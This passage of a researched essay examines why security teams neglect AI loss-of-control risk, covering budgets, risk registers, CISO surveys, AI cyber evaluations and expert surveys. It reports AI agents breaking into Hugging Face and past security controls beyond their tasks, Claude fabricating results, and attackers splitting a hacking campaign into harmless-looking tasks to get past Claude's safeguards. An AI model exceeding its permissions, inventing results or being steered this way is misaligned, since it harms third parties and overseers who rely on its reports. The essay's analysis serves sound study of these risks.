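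Their paper argues from analogy and reports no new experiments, so it can suggest where to look for problems but not how common they are. Four of its six comparisons can apply even when nobody is attacking: the late addition of safety training, reward hacking, misleading test results and the need for formal methods. This suggests that some lessons from security are relevant to misalignment.

### How much of the gap is vocabulary

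For a company that uses AI agents, the mismatch is mostly a matter of terminology. The security team can fill in most of its threat model for the backup agent, because it knows the asset, the routes to it and the available defences. In one respect it knows more about the agent's capability than about a criminal's, since it can look up exactly what the agent's account is allowed to do. It only has to replace "adversary" with something like "source of harm", as NIST did in effect when it asked about uncompromised models. It could also keep the old form and treat the agent as hostile, but it would then have to deny the agent some useful permissions.

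An AI agent can do harm with permissions that it needs for its job, so access controls can't prevent all of it. The security team also can't use a motive or a budget to predict what form the harm will take, as it might with a human attacker. Someone has to specify what the agent should achieve, check whether it did, and estimate how often it will fail. Security staff can help with the checking, but developers make many of the important decisions when they train the model.

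This difference matters more as companies give agents broader jobs. An agent that runs a company's purchasing could do far more damage within its permissions than one that may only copy files. A threat model that assumes human attackers is therefore least adequate for the agents with the broadest permissions.

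## What employers pay security staff to work on

Adapting a threat model to AI agents takes time, and most security staff don't choose what they work on. An engineer who is convinced that agents need a different approach has to persuade a manager to drop other work, and the manager has probably already committed the team's time for the year.

### How a risk gets a budget

Large organisations usually plan their security around a risk register, a ranked list of what might go wrong. It estimates how likely each event is and what it would cost, and names who has to deal with it. Incidents the organisation has already had tend to rank high, because nobody needs persuading that they can happen. Laws add duties, such as reporting the loss of personal data. An insurer may refuse to cover a company whose staff log in with only a password. Auditors check whether the company does what it is supposed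 to, and each failing they report becomes an entry with a deadline.

The chief information security officer (CISO) takes the most serious risks in the risk register to the executives who control the money. To address those risks, the executives approve staff, software, training and targets, such as installing urgent patches within 14 days. An engineer's annual review will probably refer to those targets. If a risk isn't in the register, nobody is responsible for it, and ignoring it won't hurt anyone's review.

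Australia's federal security policy, for example, requires agencies to meet a set standard for patching and locking down their applications, and the national audit office has criticised agencies for falling short, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. A security chief whose audit found late patches has an obvious reason to fix patching first, whatever he or she thinks about AI.

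CISOs may also put familiar incidents such as data breaches first because they could be held personally liable for them. Oxford Economics' *The CISO Report 2026* (2026), based on a survey of 650 CISOs conducted with the software company Splunk, describes leaders who are taking on AI governance while facing growing personal liability for security incidents.

### Money, staff and time

IANS, a research firm that advises security leaders, and the recruiter Artico Search surveyed 587 CISOs between April and August 2025. IANS's *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* (2025) puts average budget growth at 4%, down from 8% in 2024 and 17% in 2022. Fewer than half of the CISOs had a larger budget than the year before. Only 11% said they had enough staff to carry out their plans, while 53% called their teams understaffed and the rest were stretched thin. They said shortages had delayed some security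 projects and ended others.

Employers spent an average of 0.69% of revenue on security, and about 4% of their security budget on training. At those rates, a company with revenue of $1 billion would spend $6.9 million on security, including about $276,000 on training its whole security team. Any course on AI agents would have to be paid for out of that $276,000, along with every other course the team needs.

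CISOs with growing budgets prioritized cloud security and controlling who can access what. Some of that money will also restrict AI agents.

Hildreth (2026), in *2026 Report Finds Executive-Level CISO Titles More Prevalent than Ever*, reports later results from the same survey, which by then had 662 responses. Just over half of the CISOs said they could no longer fully manage everything in their remit, and nearly seven in ten were open to changing jobs within a year. Their average tenure was nine years, but this apparently covers all their time as a CISO, since most had held the role at several organisations. CISOs who may leave within a year have little career incentive to start work that might take a decade to produce results.

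CISOs have an interest in saying they need more money, and IANS and Artico Search make money by advising and recruiting them. Budgets are also growing faster in some industries. A survey of more than 200 retail and hospitality CISOs found that security spending had risen from 0.57% to 0.75% of revenue, although Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* describes the growth as gradual and tightly managed.

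These CISOs do worry about AI. It was the top concern in the retail survey, at 71%, according to Hospitality Net's *CISO Benchmark Report Finds AI Driving New Era of Cybersecurity Risk*. In ISG's *2026 Cybersecurity Study*, 58% of respondents said their budgets were too small to deal with AI-related risks. But "AI-related risks" could mean a faked phone call from the chief executive, an employee who pastes customer records into a chatbot, or an AI agent that breaks into another company. The headline figures don't separate these risks, so they don't show how many respondents were thinking about loss of control.

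### An invented risk register

A simple calculation shows why some AI risks reach the register and others don't. All the figures in this example are invented. A company can estimate the expected annual cost of an event by multiplying its probability in a given year, p, by its cost, C, and by the share of that cost the company would bear, s:

expected annual cost = p × C × s

Suppose a firm has a 5% chance each year of a ransomware attack, in which criminals encrypt its files and demand payment to unlock them. An attack would cost $10 million, and the firm would bear all of it. The expected cost is 0.05 × $10 million, or $500,000 a year.

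Now suppose there is a 0.5% chance each year of an AI disaster that costs society $10 billion. The expected cost to society is $50 million a year. If the firm would bear one ten-thousandth of the damage, it would lose $1 million in the disaster, so its expected cost is $5,000 a year. The expected cost of ransomware on the firm's risk register is 100 times higher.

Finally, suppose AI agents start breaking into firms directly. If a firm has a 2% chance of a break-in each year, and a break-in would cost it $5 million, the expected cost is $100,000 a year, and the risk belongs on the firm's risk register.

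| Event (invented figures) | Chance per year | Cost if it happens | Expected annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware attack on the firm | 5% | $10 million | $500,000 |
| Break-in at the firm by AI agents | 2% | $5 million | $100,000 |
| Societal AI disaster, firm's share | 0.5% | $1 million | $5,000 |
| Societal AI disaster, all of society | 0.5% | $10 billion | $50 million |

Nobody knows the probability of an AI disaster, but even if it were 5% a year instead of 0.5%, the expected cost to the firm would rise only to $50,000, a tenth of the figure for ransomware. Better arguments that a disaster is likely would therefore do little to change the firm's priorities.

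The firm may be right about which problem is bigger. Ransomware would cost 10,000 such firms $5 billion a year in total, far more than the expected cost of the disaster. But suppose a $1 million-a-year research programme would halve the chance of the disaster. Society would save $25 million a year, but the firm would save only $2,500, so it would never pay for the programme alone. If 10,000 firms bore the whole loss equally and split the bill, each would pay $100 a year and save $2,500. Even then, each firm would be better off if the others paid and it didn't.

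If a firm's AI agent breaks into another company, the victim bears the loss unless a court makes the firm pay. Once such a ruling becomes likely, the firm has a financial reason to restrict its agent. Legal liability works less well for the largest disasters, because a firm worth $200 million can't pay for $10 billion of damage, and no one could sue after human extinction.

On this reasoning, an ordinary employer will pay for work on AI-assisted fraud, leaks through AI tools, and AI agents that are hijacked or damage its systems. It will pay for almost no work on preventing a society-wide loss of control over AI. The calculation is different for governments, which are supposed to count losses to the whole country, and for AI companies, whose own models could cause such a loss.

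Employers have reason to pay for work on AI that acts on its own as well as AI that someone directs, since an agent that goes wrong by itself can still cost its owner a lot of money. On 27 July 2026, GovTechReview reported that the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber and intelligence agency, had urged care in using AI agents for cyber defence. The warning followed news of that month's break-in by OpenAI's agents. A CISO who wants to add agents to the risk register can now cite both an incident and official advice.

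### What Mileva could sell

Harriet Farlow tried to sell AI security before employers listed it in their risk registers. She had been acting technical director of the Australian Signals Directorate's AI Hub, and founded Mileva Security Labs in 2023. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *Harriet Farlow’s AI cybersecurity journey to startup leadership*, national security officials took attacks on AI very seriously, but most private organisations she spoke to in 2022 had never heard of the subject. She was asking customers to worry about these attacks when "the only evidence for this was classified".

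Farlow and Banfield's submission to the Australian government, *The Case for Including AI Security in the 2030 Cyber Security Strategy*, argued that the security of AI systems should count as an extension of cybersecurity. Organisations that accepted this could fund AI security from an existing budget rather than a new one.

Farlow wrote in 2026 that most organisations had shown little interest in highly capable AI or long-term safety. They cared about privacy, compliance, governance and their reputations, so she sold them help with those. She concluded that security professionals don't reject concerns about loss of control, but that their employers pay them to solve other problems. She advertises her training course as useful for compliance and job prospects, though it also covers AI safety.

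This account warrants some care. Farlow wrote it for the online forum LessWrong, which automatically rejected it under a rule against machine-written text. A moderator explains in *New LessWrong editor also an update to our LLM policy* that the rule exists to preserve posts as people's own testimony. An automatic rejection doesn't prove that a machine wrote the post or that anything in it is false, but it matters for a first-hand account because readers want to know that the author chose the words. Farlow also has a commercial interest in the argument. The author's note to her book, *Practical AI Security* (Farlow, 2026), lists training among the services Mileva sells.

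Farlow told UNSW BusinessThink that slow procurement, late payment and customers' unfamiliarity with the subject left Mileva unable to pay its staff, and that she had to let most of them go. She told Pandagle (2026), in *Society, Sacrifice, and Realistic Attack Scenarios*, that Mileva won a government contract in 2025 that paid only on delivery, and that she sold her house to keep the company going. The customer was the Australian Bureau of Statistics, and HerCanberra's *How this Canberra female-led firm beat big consulting* describes the job as developing a security framework and guidance on assessing risks. That fits Farlow's claim that organisations buy help with governance.

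These articles rely mostly on Farlow's own word, and none confirms that she offered customers long-term safety work and they turned it down. The threat that private companies ignored in her early years was mainly ordinary human adversaries attacking AI systems. Her difficulties may therefore show that employers are slow to pay for any new kind of security, especially from a small company.

Farlow is hopeful that compliance can lead to broader work, because a new rule creates a budget for training, and some of the people trained may later work on AI safety. This could happen, but a compliance budget mostly pays for what the rule requires. A team can learn to document every AI tool it uses and pass its audit without considering whether one of those tools might pursue the wrong goal.

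### The "Mythos-ready" briefing

Security leaders can respond to AI quickly when it threatens their own organisations. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model far better than its predecessors at turning software flaws into working attacks, and CISOs began asking one another what to do. Rob Lee says in *The Mythos CISO Briefing* that he, Gadi Evron and Rich Mogull wrote a 30-page answer between a Friday and the following Sunday. More than 60 people contributed, including Schneier and Heather Adkins, who had written the "singularity event" essay with Evron, and Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency.

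The briefing, *The AI Vulnerability Storm: Building a "Mythos-ready" Security Program*, has a list of 11 actions in order of urgency and a 13-entry risk register that CISOs could take to a meeting. Lee thought most commentary on Mythos was no use to a CISO with a meeting on Monday morning, because it either predicted disaster or dismissed the model as marketing.

One entry covers how quickly attackers can use a patch. When a software company fixes a flaw, an attacker can compare the old and new versions to work out what the flaw was. AI makes this faster, which adds to the patching problem that Schneier, Adkins and Evron had described. Another entry warns that defenders who don't use AI agents will be too slow to keep up with attackers who do. Lee says that 250 CISOs reacted predictably when told their teams had to change.

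The first recommended action is to have AI agents examine the organisation's own code, which Lee thought a team could start that day. Another is for CISOs to update their risk models. The writers added this late, when they realised that the register listed outdated models as a risk but no action addressed them. The last action is to set up VulnOps, the routine search for flaws described in the "singularity event" essay.

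The briefing also gives CISOs legal arguments for their boards. If AI can find flaws cheaply, a company that doesn't use it may have to explain why that wasn't negligent. Lee cites the EU's AI Act as a source of pressure from August 2026. But The National Law Review reported that by the end of July the EU had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay would have weakened the case of a CISO who was relying on the original deadline to get funding.

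The entries Lee describes concern faster attacks, slow defenders, legal exposure and the confusion caused by hype. He doesn't mention loss of control. The register is matched to OWASP's list of risks for AI agents, so other entries may cover some of the ways a company's own agents can fail. But the emphasis is on people who use AI to attack, and the main advice is to use more AI in defence.

Lee's framing of the risks may also have made loss of control harder to include. He insisted on describing every risk as a faster version of an old one, and removed the word "unprecedented" wherever he found it. This was good advice about software flaws, because a company that already installs patches can adjust its schedule. It is less useful for a company whose agent might pursue the wrong goal, since the company may have no plan to speed up. The briefing also tells CISOs that "Long-term goals should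 be considered as a quarter away at most." That may be right for patching, but it leaves little room to plan for a danger that might be years away.

Workload can't fully explain why security leaders pay so little attention to loss of control. Most of the people who worked on the briefing were presumably already busy, yet they spent a weekend on it. The threat was new and alarming, but it also concerned systems they already had to protect, and they could recommend steps to take on Monday.

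### Complacency and present duties

David Manheim, in *Security Complacency Meets Frontier AI*, argues that much of the world is "secure by apathy". Many phones, email servers and household devices are easy to break into, but attackers leave them alone because an attack would cost more than it earned. AI could remove that protection without finding any new kind of flaw.

Suppose 2% of attempts to rob ordinary households online succeed and each success earns $1,000, so that an attempt earns $20 on average. A criminal who needs an hour for each attempt would probably look for richer victims, but if software could make an attempt for 50 cents, it would be worth attacking everybody. Manheim thinks even a success rate of a couple of per cent could overwhelm the people who have to respond.

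He cites FBI figures showing that reported losses from internet crime have grown by about 40% a year and are approaching $20 billion. But he notes that only a small fraction of these losses come from hacking, and most of the rest come from scams people carry out without automation. The figures don't show that AI has caused the growth.

Manheim wrote this soon after Anthropic reported a Chinese hacking campaign run partly by AI, a report he considered exaggerated. He wasn't sure models could yet help unskilled attackers work on a large scale. Mythos has since made his concern about the cost of attacks look more pressing.

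His charge of complacency concerns AI-enabled attacks, not loss of control. He says he isn't writing about existential risk, and that AI-enabled attacks are far less severe but probably more immediate. He also directs much of his criticism at companies that could fix the underlying problems but don't have to. A bank's security team can't rewrite the operating system it buys or stop phone networks from carrying fraudulent calls. Often, the companies that could do more don't pay for the damage, much like the firm in the risk-register example.

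Some security professionals would reply that neglecting present attacks to prepare for distant ones would also be a failure. If a hospital engineer delays a patch to read about superintelligence, criminals could shut down the hospital's computers and patients may suffer, while the risk from superintelligence will be no lower. The Australian advisory that iTnews reported on similarly tells agencies to put existing security standards into practice, and says they don't need the most advanced AI models to stay protected. Manheim would presumably welcome that advice, since he also complains about unpatched systems.

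The reply is convincing for staff who could do nothing useful about the distant risk even if they had time. It is less convincing for industries and governments, which could fund research on loss of control without taking anyone off patching. In the invented example, $100 a year from each firm would have been enough. So an engineer can be right to spend the week on ransomware even if society spends too little on the larger danger.

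Manheim would like the law to hold AI companies responsible when criminals use their systems to do harm. The companies would then bear some of the cost that now falls on victims, so they would have a reason to include it in their risk registers and pay their security staff to reduce it.

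## Distrust of AI claims, and how well it has held up

Some security professionals have the time and money to work on AI risk but don't, because they have looked at the warnings and found them unconvincing. They had good reasons in 2025, and one widely repeated claim they rejected turned out to have almost no evidence behind it. But AI systems have since done some of the things that sceptics considered far off.

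### Reasons for doubt

Security companies were selling AI long before ChatGPT. Spam filters and programs that look for odd network traffic have used machine learning for decades, yet the people who use them still face more alerts than they can check. They expect to be disappointed when a company announces another breakthrough. After Anthropic announced Mythos, *Mythos or mirage* (Jowers, 2026), a consultancy's blog post, warned that "unbridled enthusiasm usually precedes a sobering reality check". Stifel hoped the field could avoid a "cycle of hyperventilation" over new models.

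This fatigue has a sound basis. If companies describe ordinary products and real advances in the same words, buyers learn almost nothing from those words. Suppose a buyer thinks one new product in ten is a real advance. If every company with a real advance advertises it as one, and 90% of the others do the same, the advertisement should raise the buyer's estimate only from 10% to about 11%, since 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.11. An independent test is much more informative. If 90% of real advances pass it and only 10% of ordinary products do, a pass should raise the estimate to 50%. These figures are invented, but they show how a buyer can reasonably ignore announcements and still have good reason to consider test results.

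Tests also have problems, because they can leave out difficulties that real attackers face. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a common test of hacking skill, the organisers hide a piece of text behind a flaw, and the player has to exploit the flaw to read it. The player knows there is a flaw to find and usually faces nobody trying to stop the attack, while an intruder on a company's network can't count on either.

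Many security professionals also fear that talk of distant dangers will draw money and attention away from present duties such as patching.

### The July 2025 roundtable

On 17 July 2025, about fifty people from government, industry, universities and think tanks met at the National Press Club in Washington to discuss AI and cybersecurity. The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, hosted the meeting with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit best known for its 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. The institute also funded the event and supplied one of the three background papers. According to the federation's *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), participants broadly agreed that attackers' adoption of AI had been "incremental, not transformative". One said that criminals make plenty of money without AI and have no reason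 to build new tools while the old ones work.

This finding is more believable because it doesn't obviously help the funder, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI. But the published summary gives no vote count and doesn't name the people who held each opinion. The guests came from AI and national security policy as well as cybersecurity, so a reader can't tell how many security specialists agreed.

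"Incremental" described what attackers were doing at the time, and participants were more worried about what might follow. They expected AI to help defenders find and patch flaws, which would push criminals towards deceiving people with faked voices and better phishing. They discussed research suggesting that AI agents could complete software tasks of about an hour in half of attempts, and warned against mistaking that limit for safety. They also worried that agents trained to finish tasks might learn to get round safeguards. They noted that this had so far happened in controlled experiments but not in real cyber incidents. That stopped being true within about a year, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

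Oliver Stephenson of the Federation, who wrote the other two background papers, reminded both professions of their record of wrong predictions about AI. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them in five to ten years, but it had not done so by 2025. In 1997 an astrophysicist at Princeton thought a computer might need a hundred years to beat the best human players at Go, but one did so after 19 years.

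Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, published later in 2025, was about catastrophes, such as an attack on a power grid or nuclear facility. John Halstead of the Centre for the Governance of AI pointed out that NotPetya, a 2017 worm that may have been the most expensive cyberattack in history, cost about $10 billion, and that other very large attacks have usually cost hundreds of millions. He thought an AI that could break into the most secure systems would be "very close to AGI", meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas. Schneier said that early attempts to have an AI break into a network by itself had produced poor results, though he expected them to improve. Juraj Jánošík, head of AI at the security company ESET, thought the field was far from a model that could act without a person to give it a purpose.

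Carissa Véliz, who works on AI ethics at Oxford, objected that the technology is too new for anyone to have records for estimating its risks, so people might feel safer than they are. This is a fair reply to Halstead, because skilled people had to plan and build the attacks in his figures, and the cost of those attacks may be a poor guide to what happens when software can do more of the work.

### Claims that fell apart

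In April 2025, the working paper *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) claimed that AI drove 80% of the ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. Two researchers at MIT's Sloan School of Management and two employees of the company Safe Security wrote it. That September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, an article on a security news site, that the statistic "isn't theoretical" and came from real-world data.

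The data were real, but they didn't measure the use of AI. Siegel and colleagues counted 2,811 attacks and linked 2,272 of them, or 80.83%, to AI. Their table lists eight gangs that supposedly used AI, including LockBit (815 attacks) and RansomHub (548). The eight totals add up to exactly 2,272, so they counted every attack by those gangs as an AI attack. Under this method, if a gang used a chatbot once to edit an email, all of its attacks would be attributed to AI.

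The evidence that the gangs used AI was thin. For LockBit, RansomHub, ALPHV and BlackBasta, the table cites advisories from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. These four gangs account for 1,707 of the 2,272 attacks, or 75%. Gooding (2025) pointed out in *Security Community Slams MIT-Linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* that none of the CISA advisories mentions AI. For Akira, the source is an article whose headline warned that the gang was "poised" to launch AI-driven attacks in 2025, after the period in question. The paper also calls NotPetya an AI-powered attack, though that worm followed fixed instructions.

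TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that the security researchers Kevin Beaumont and Marcus Hutchins rejected the paper, with Beaumont dismissing its findings as almost complete nonsense and Hutchins laughing at its methods. MIT took the paper down and said a revised version was coming, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*. The sceptics were right, but the claim had circulated for about six months before they forced its withdrawal.

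Beaumont went further than rejecting the 80% figure. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes him as writing that incident responders still see intruders get in through "the classics", such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices, and that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". The first claim rests on investigators' experience. The second is harder to prove from their records, which may not show whether attackers used AI. If a criminal used a language model to write the email that stole a password, the investigator would probably still record a stolen password.

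In August 2025 ESET announced that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, PromptLock, and Transformer's otherwise sceptical article mentioned the discovery. Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project* reported that the program was a research prototype from New York University. ESET replied that it was still the first known case, which may be true, but no criminal had used it. The prototype did show that such an attack was possible, for about 70 cents in commercial model fees.

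Larger numbers need the same scrutiny. One of Stephenson's background papers repeats an estimate, from a web page of the security company SentinelOne, that cybercrime will cost $23 trillion a year by 2027. That equals the cost of 2,300 NotPetya attacks every year. Cybercrime includes very many small frauds, so the comparison doesn't disprove the estimate, but readers should want to know how it was calculated.

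### What AI systems did next

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge finished in August 2025, three weeks after the roundtable. Seven teams had built systems to find and patch flaws without human help, using language models alongside older techniques such as fuzzing. Unlike the 2016 contest that Mayhem won, this one used real open-source software, in which the organisers had planted flaws. DARPA reported that the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, and that they also found 18 flaws nobody had planted. The results supported the roundtable's expectation that AI would help defenders. They showed less about attackers, who also have to get into a network and avoid detection.

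In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. The attackers had presented the work to Claude as legitimate security testing and split it into tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of important decisions.

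Manheim was one of many who doubted this account. Outsiders couldn't check it because Anthropic hadn't published indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as network addresses, that let other defenders look for the same intruder. Anthropic also sells the model whose abilities it was describing. It admitted that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work. The share of work is also an awkward measure, because a person who picks the target and approves each break-in may direct the whole operation while doing little of the work.

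Better evidence came in April 2026 from a government body that doesn't sell AI models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes how researchers gave Mythos access to a simulated company network and told it to attack. The simulation, called "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos also solved 73% of the institute's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could solve any of these tasks before April 2025.

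OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to finish the 32 steps, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In May a newer version of Mythos finished them in six of ten attempts. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that this version also succeeded in three of ten attempts at "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had finished before. With only ten attempts, a model that succeeds three times could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and one that succeeds six times could have a rate from about 26% to 88%. The rise from three to six on the 32 steps could therefore be luck, but finishing "Cooling Tower" was new.

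A simple calculation helps explain why success seemed so sudden. If every step were equally hard and a model had one try at each, its chance of finishing all 32 would be p^32, where p is its chance of completing a single step. A model that completes 90% of steps would finish only about 3% of attacks. At 96.3% it would finish 30%, and at 98.4% it would finish 60%. Real steps differ in difficulty and a model can try again, so these figures aren't estimates of Mythos's performance. But they show how someone who watched only for completed attacks could see almost no progress until the model could complete nearly every step.

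The institute also had trouble keeping up with the pace. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could do was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time within a fixed budget of text, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The change raised the implied growth from about 2.8 times a year to nearly six times. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says it is unclear whether this is a new, faster trend.

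Sceptics suspected that Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos's abilities too. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) assessed the public evidence on developing exploits and on finding flaws separately. On an index of about 15 benchmarks, most of which test exploits, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. Some people had thought Mythos was no better than GPT-5.5 because they were looking at results from an early version of Mythos, which did perform about as well as GPT-5.5.

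The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, after Anthropic began giving selected companies access to Mythos. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's abilities were not just hype, and that it was a large advance in developing exploits and possibly a modest one in finding flaws.

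### Forecasts that failed and doubts that remain

Schneier's remark that AI did poorly when told to break into a network was out of date by the following April, at least for networks that nobody was defending. He had said that AI would improve, so at most he misjudged how soon. The roundtable's figure of about an hour was also soon out of date, though the comparison is loose because Mythos finished its 20-hour attack in fewer than half of its attempts. Progress also outpaced the UK institute's own trend lines, so sceptics were not the only ones surprised.

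Halstead's claim about the most secure systems is still untested. The UK institute's simulated networks had no active defenders, and the tests did not penalize the models for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute says only that Mythos can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access to them. It is building harder tests with active defences, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The existing tests don't contradict Jánošík's claim about purpose either, because the researchers told the model what to attack. The Hugging Face break-in is harder to reconcile with that claim, because OpenAI's agents had been given a task, but nobody had asked them to attack that company.

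More skill at hacking doesn't necessarily mean more damage, either. Epoch AI notes the sceptics' point that no cyber catastrophe followed the launch of GPT-5.5. The damage depends partly on how much AI helps defenders. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that cyberspace favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and considered how AI might change each. For example, attackers need to succeed only once, but defenders control the network and can monitor it. He found no single answer to whether AI will favour attack or defence, and called his assessments preliminary.

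The testers and the sceptics largely agree on what to do now. After watching Mythos take over a network, the AI Security Institute advised organisations to install updates, control access, configure their systems securely and keep good logs. Beaumont would presumably recommend much the same. Organisations could follow most of this advice without paying attention to announcements about AI.

### Hacking skill and loss of control

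None of these results shows that an AI system wants to escape human control or would try to. Mythos attacked the simulated network because researchers told it to. A model could be excellent at hacking and still do only what its operators ask, so a security expert can accept every result from the UK institute and still doubt that AI will pursue goals of its own.

The results do matter to anyone whose doubts were about ability. For control to be lost this way, an AI system must try to get past its restrictions and succeed. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance that a system will try at 1%, and the chance that it would succeed if it tried at 10%. The combined risk is 0.1%. If better hacking raises the chance of success to 80%, the combined risk rises to 0.8%, which is eight times as high but still below 1%. Hacking tests don't measure how likely a system is to try. Evidence about that has to come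 from elsewhere, such as Irregular's finding that agents given harmless tasks sometimes broke through security controls to finish them.

Developers also can't easily avoid the problem by not building hacking models. The Decoder reports that the UK institute thinks skill at cyberattacks is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. An agent that a company buys to write software or manage its servers may therefore be a capable hacker even if nobody intended it to be. If the agent pursued the wrong goal, the company would need stronger restrictions to contain it than it would have a year earlier.

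### Whether exposure changes minds

People who worry about AI often suggest that sceptics would worry too if they knew more about the subject. The best-known evidence for this comes from AI experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people who work in or study machine learning, most of them academics. It asked how familiar they were with four ideas from AI safety, and how far they agreed with nine statements about risk.

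Respondents who knew least about AI safety tended to worry least. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of systems with different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, and only 21% of respondents knew the idea well or fairly well. Scalable oversight means ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Among respondents familiar with it, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement.

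The correlations are weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in that belief. Some of this correlation may come from the safety researchers, who made up about 9% of the sample. They know the terms because of their jobs, and they disagreed with that belief far more strongly than anyone else. They could produce a correlation across the whole sample even if familiarity made no difference to the others.

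Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Only about 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied, so those with strong opinions may be overrepresented. Some respondents were both concerned and skeptical, a position not far from Schneier's. Before the reading exercise, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

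Field also ran an experiment, a better test of whether exposure changes minds. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts to read. Three warned about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a magazine article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Respondents then rated the nine statements again. Concern rose slightly, but the data weren't strong enough to show that the readings had an effect. Each text took less than five minutes, so a longer course might still change minds. Farlow has reported that her students grew alarmed, but she chose to teach the subject and they presumably chose to study it.

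Field's results provide even less evidence about security staff. He recruited mainly from authors at a machine-learning conference, along with doctoral students and members of an AI safety fellowship, and he didn't include security professionals as a group. Security professionals may know some of the same ideas by other names. For example, an incident responder who has never heard of instrumental convergence has probably noticed that intruders with very different aims all start by stealing passwords and securing a way back in.

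Security staff also have other reasons for doubt. Beaumont rejected the ransomware paper because it contradicted what investigators find after real break-ins, and knowing more AI safety terms would have given him no reason to change his mind. To test whether exposure matters in this profession, researchers could offer a long course on AI safety to a few hundred security staff, randomly choose who takes it first, and compare the two groups before the second one starts.

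## Separate meetings, reading and careers, and attempts to join them

When security professionals and AI safety researchers go to different conferences, read different websites and hear about jobs from different people, the security professionals are less likely to come across arguments about loss of control, and so less likely to be persuaded by them.

### Where each profession meets

Much of the security profession meets in Las Vegas each August. Goldman (2025), who covers AI for Fortune, lists Black Hat and DEF CON among the year's biggest security conferences, and BSides Las Vegas takes place in the same week. Fortune (2024) reported that DEF CON combines new research with karaoke and pool parties where hackers dunk government officials. Academics in the field also have peer-reviewed conferences, such as the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

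AI safety researchers are more likely to meet at machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, or to publish on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites. Many work at small institutes that depend on grants. The review of red-team papers described earlier found a similar separation between people who test networks and those who test AI models.

Security conferences cover AI, but a visitor could spend a week in their AI sessions without meeting anyone who works on misalignment. The newsletter tl;dr sec summarised the AI talks at the three Las Vegas events in 2024. In one talk, two Instacart engineers presented a bot that gives staff temporary access to critical systems. In another, researchers showed a phishing program that chooses targets, looks them up, writes and sends the emails, and checks the results. Black Hat also hosts an AI Summit for executives,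 investors and technology vendors.

The professions mix more when the subject is attacks on AI. In December 2025 the machine-learning conference EurIPS included *Foundations of Language Model Security*. In June 2026 a Stanford conference had academics, an Anthropic researcher and the independent hacker Johann Rehberger on the same programme.

AI agents have given cybersecurity and AI safety experts a shared subject that is closer to loss of control. At an April 2026 meeting of the National Academies forum on cyber resilience, panellists from NIST, Microsoft and elsewhere discussed how to contain AI systems that act on their own. A month later, two AI safety organisations, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, held the *AViD Workshop 2026* alongside the IEEE symposium. More than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how to produce evidence about an AI system's properties.

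### Insularity on both sides

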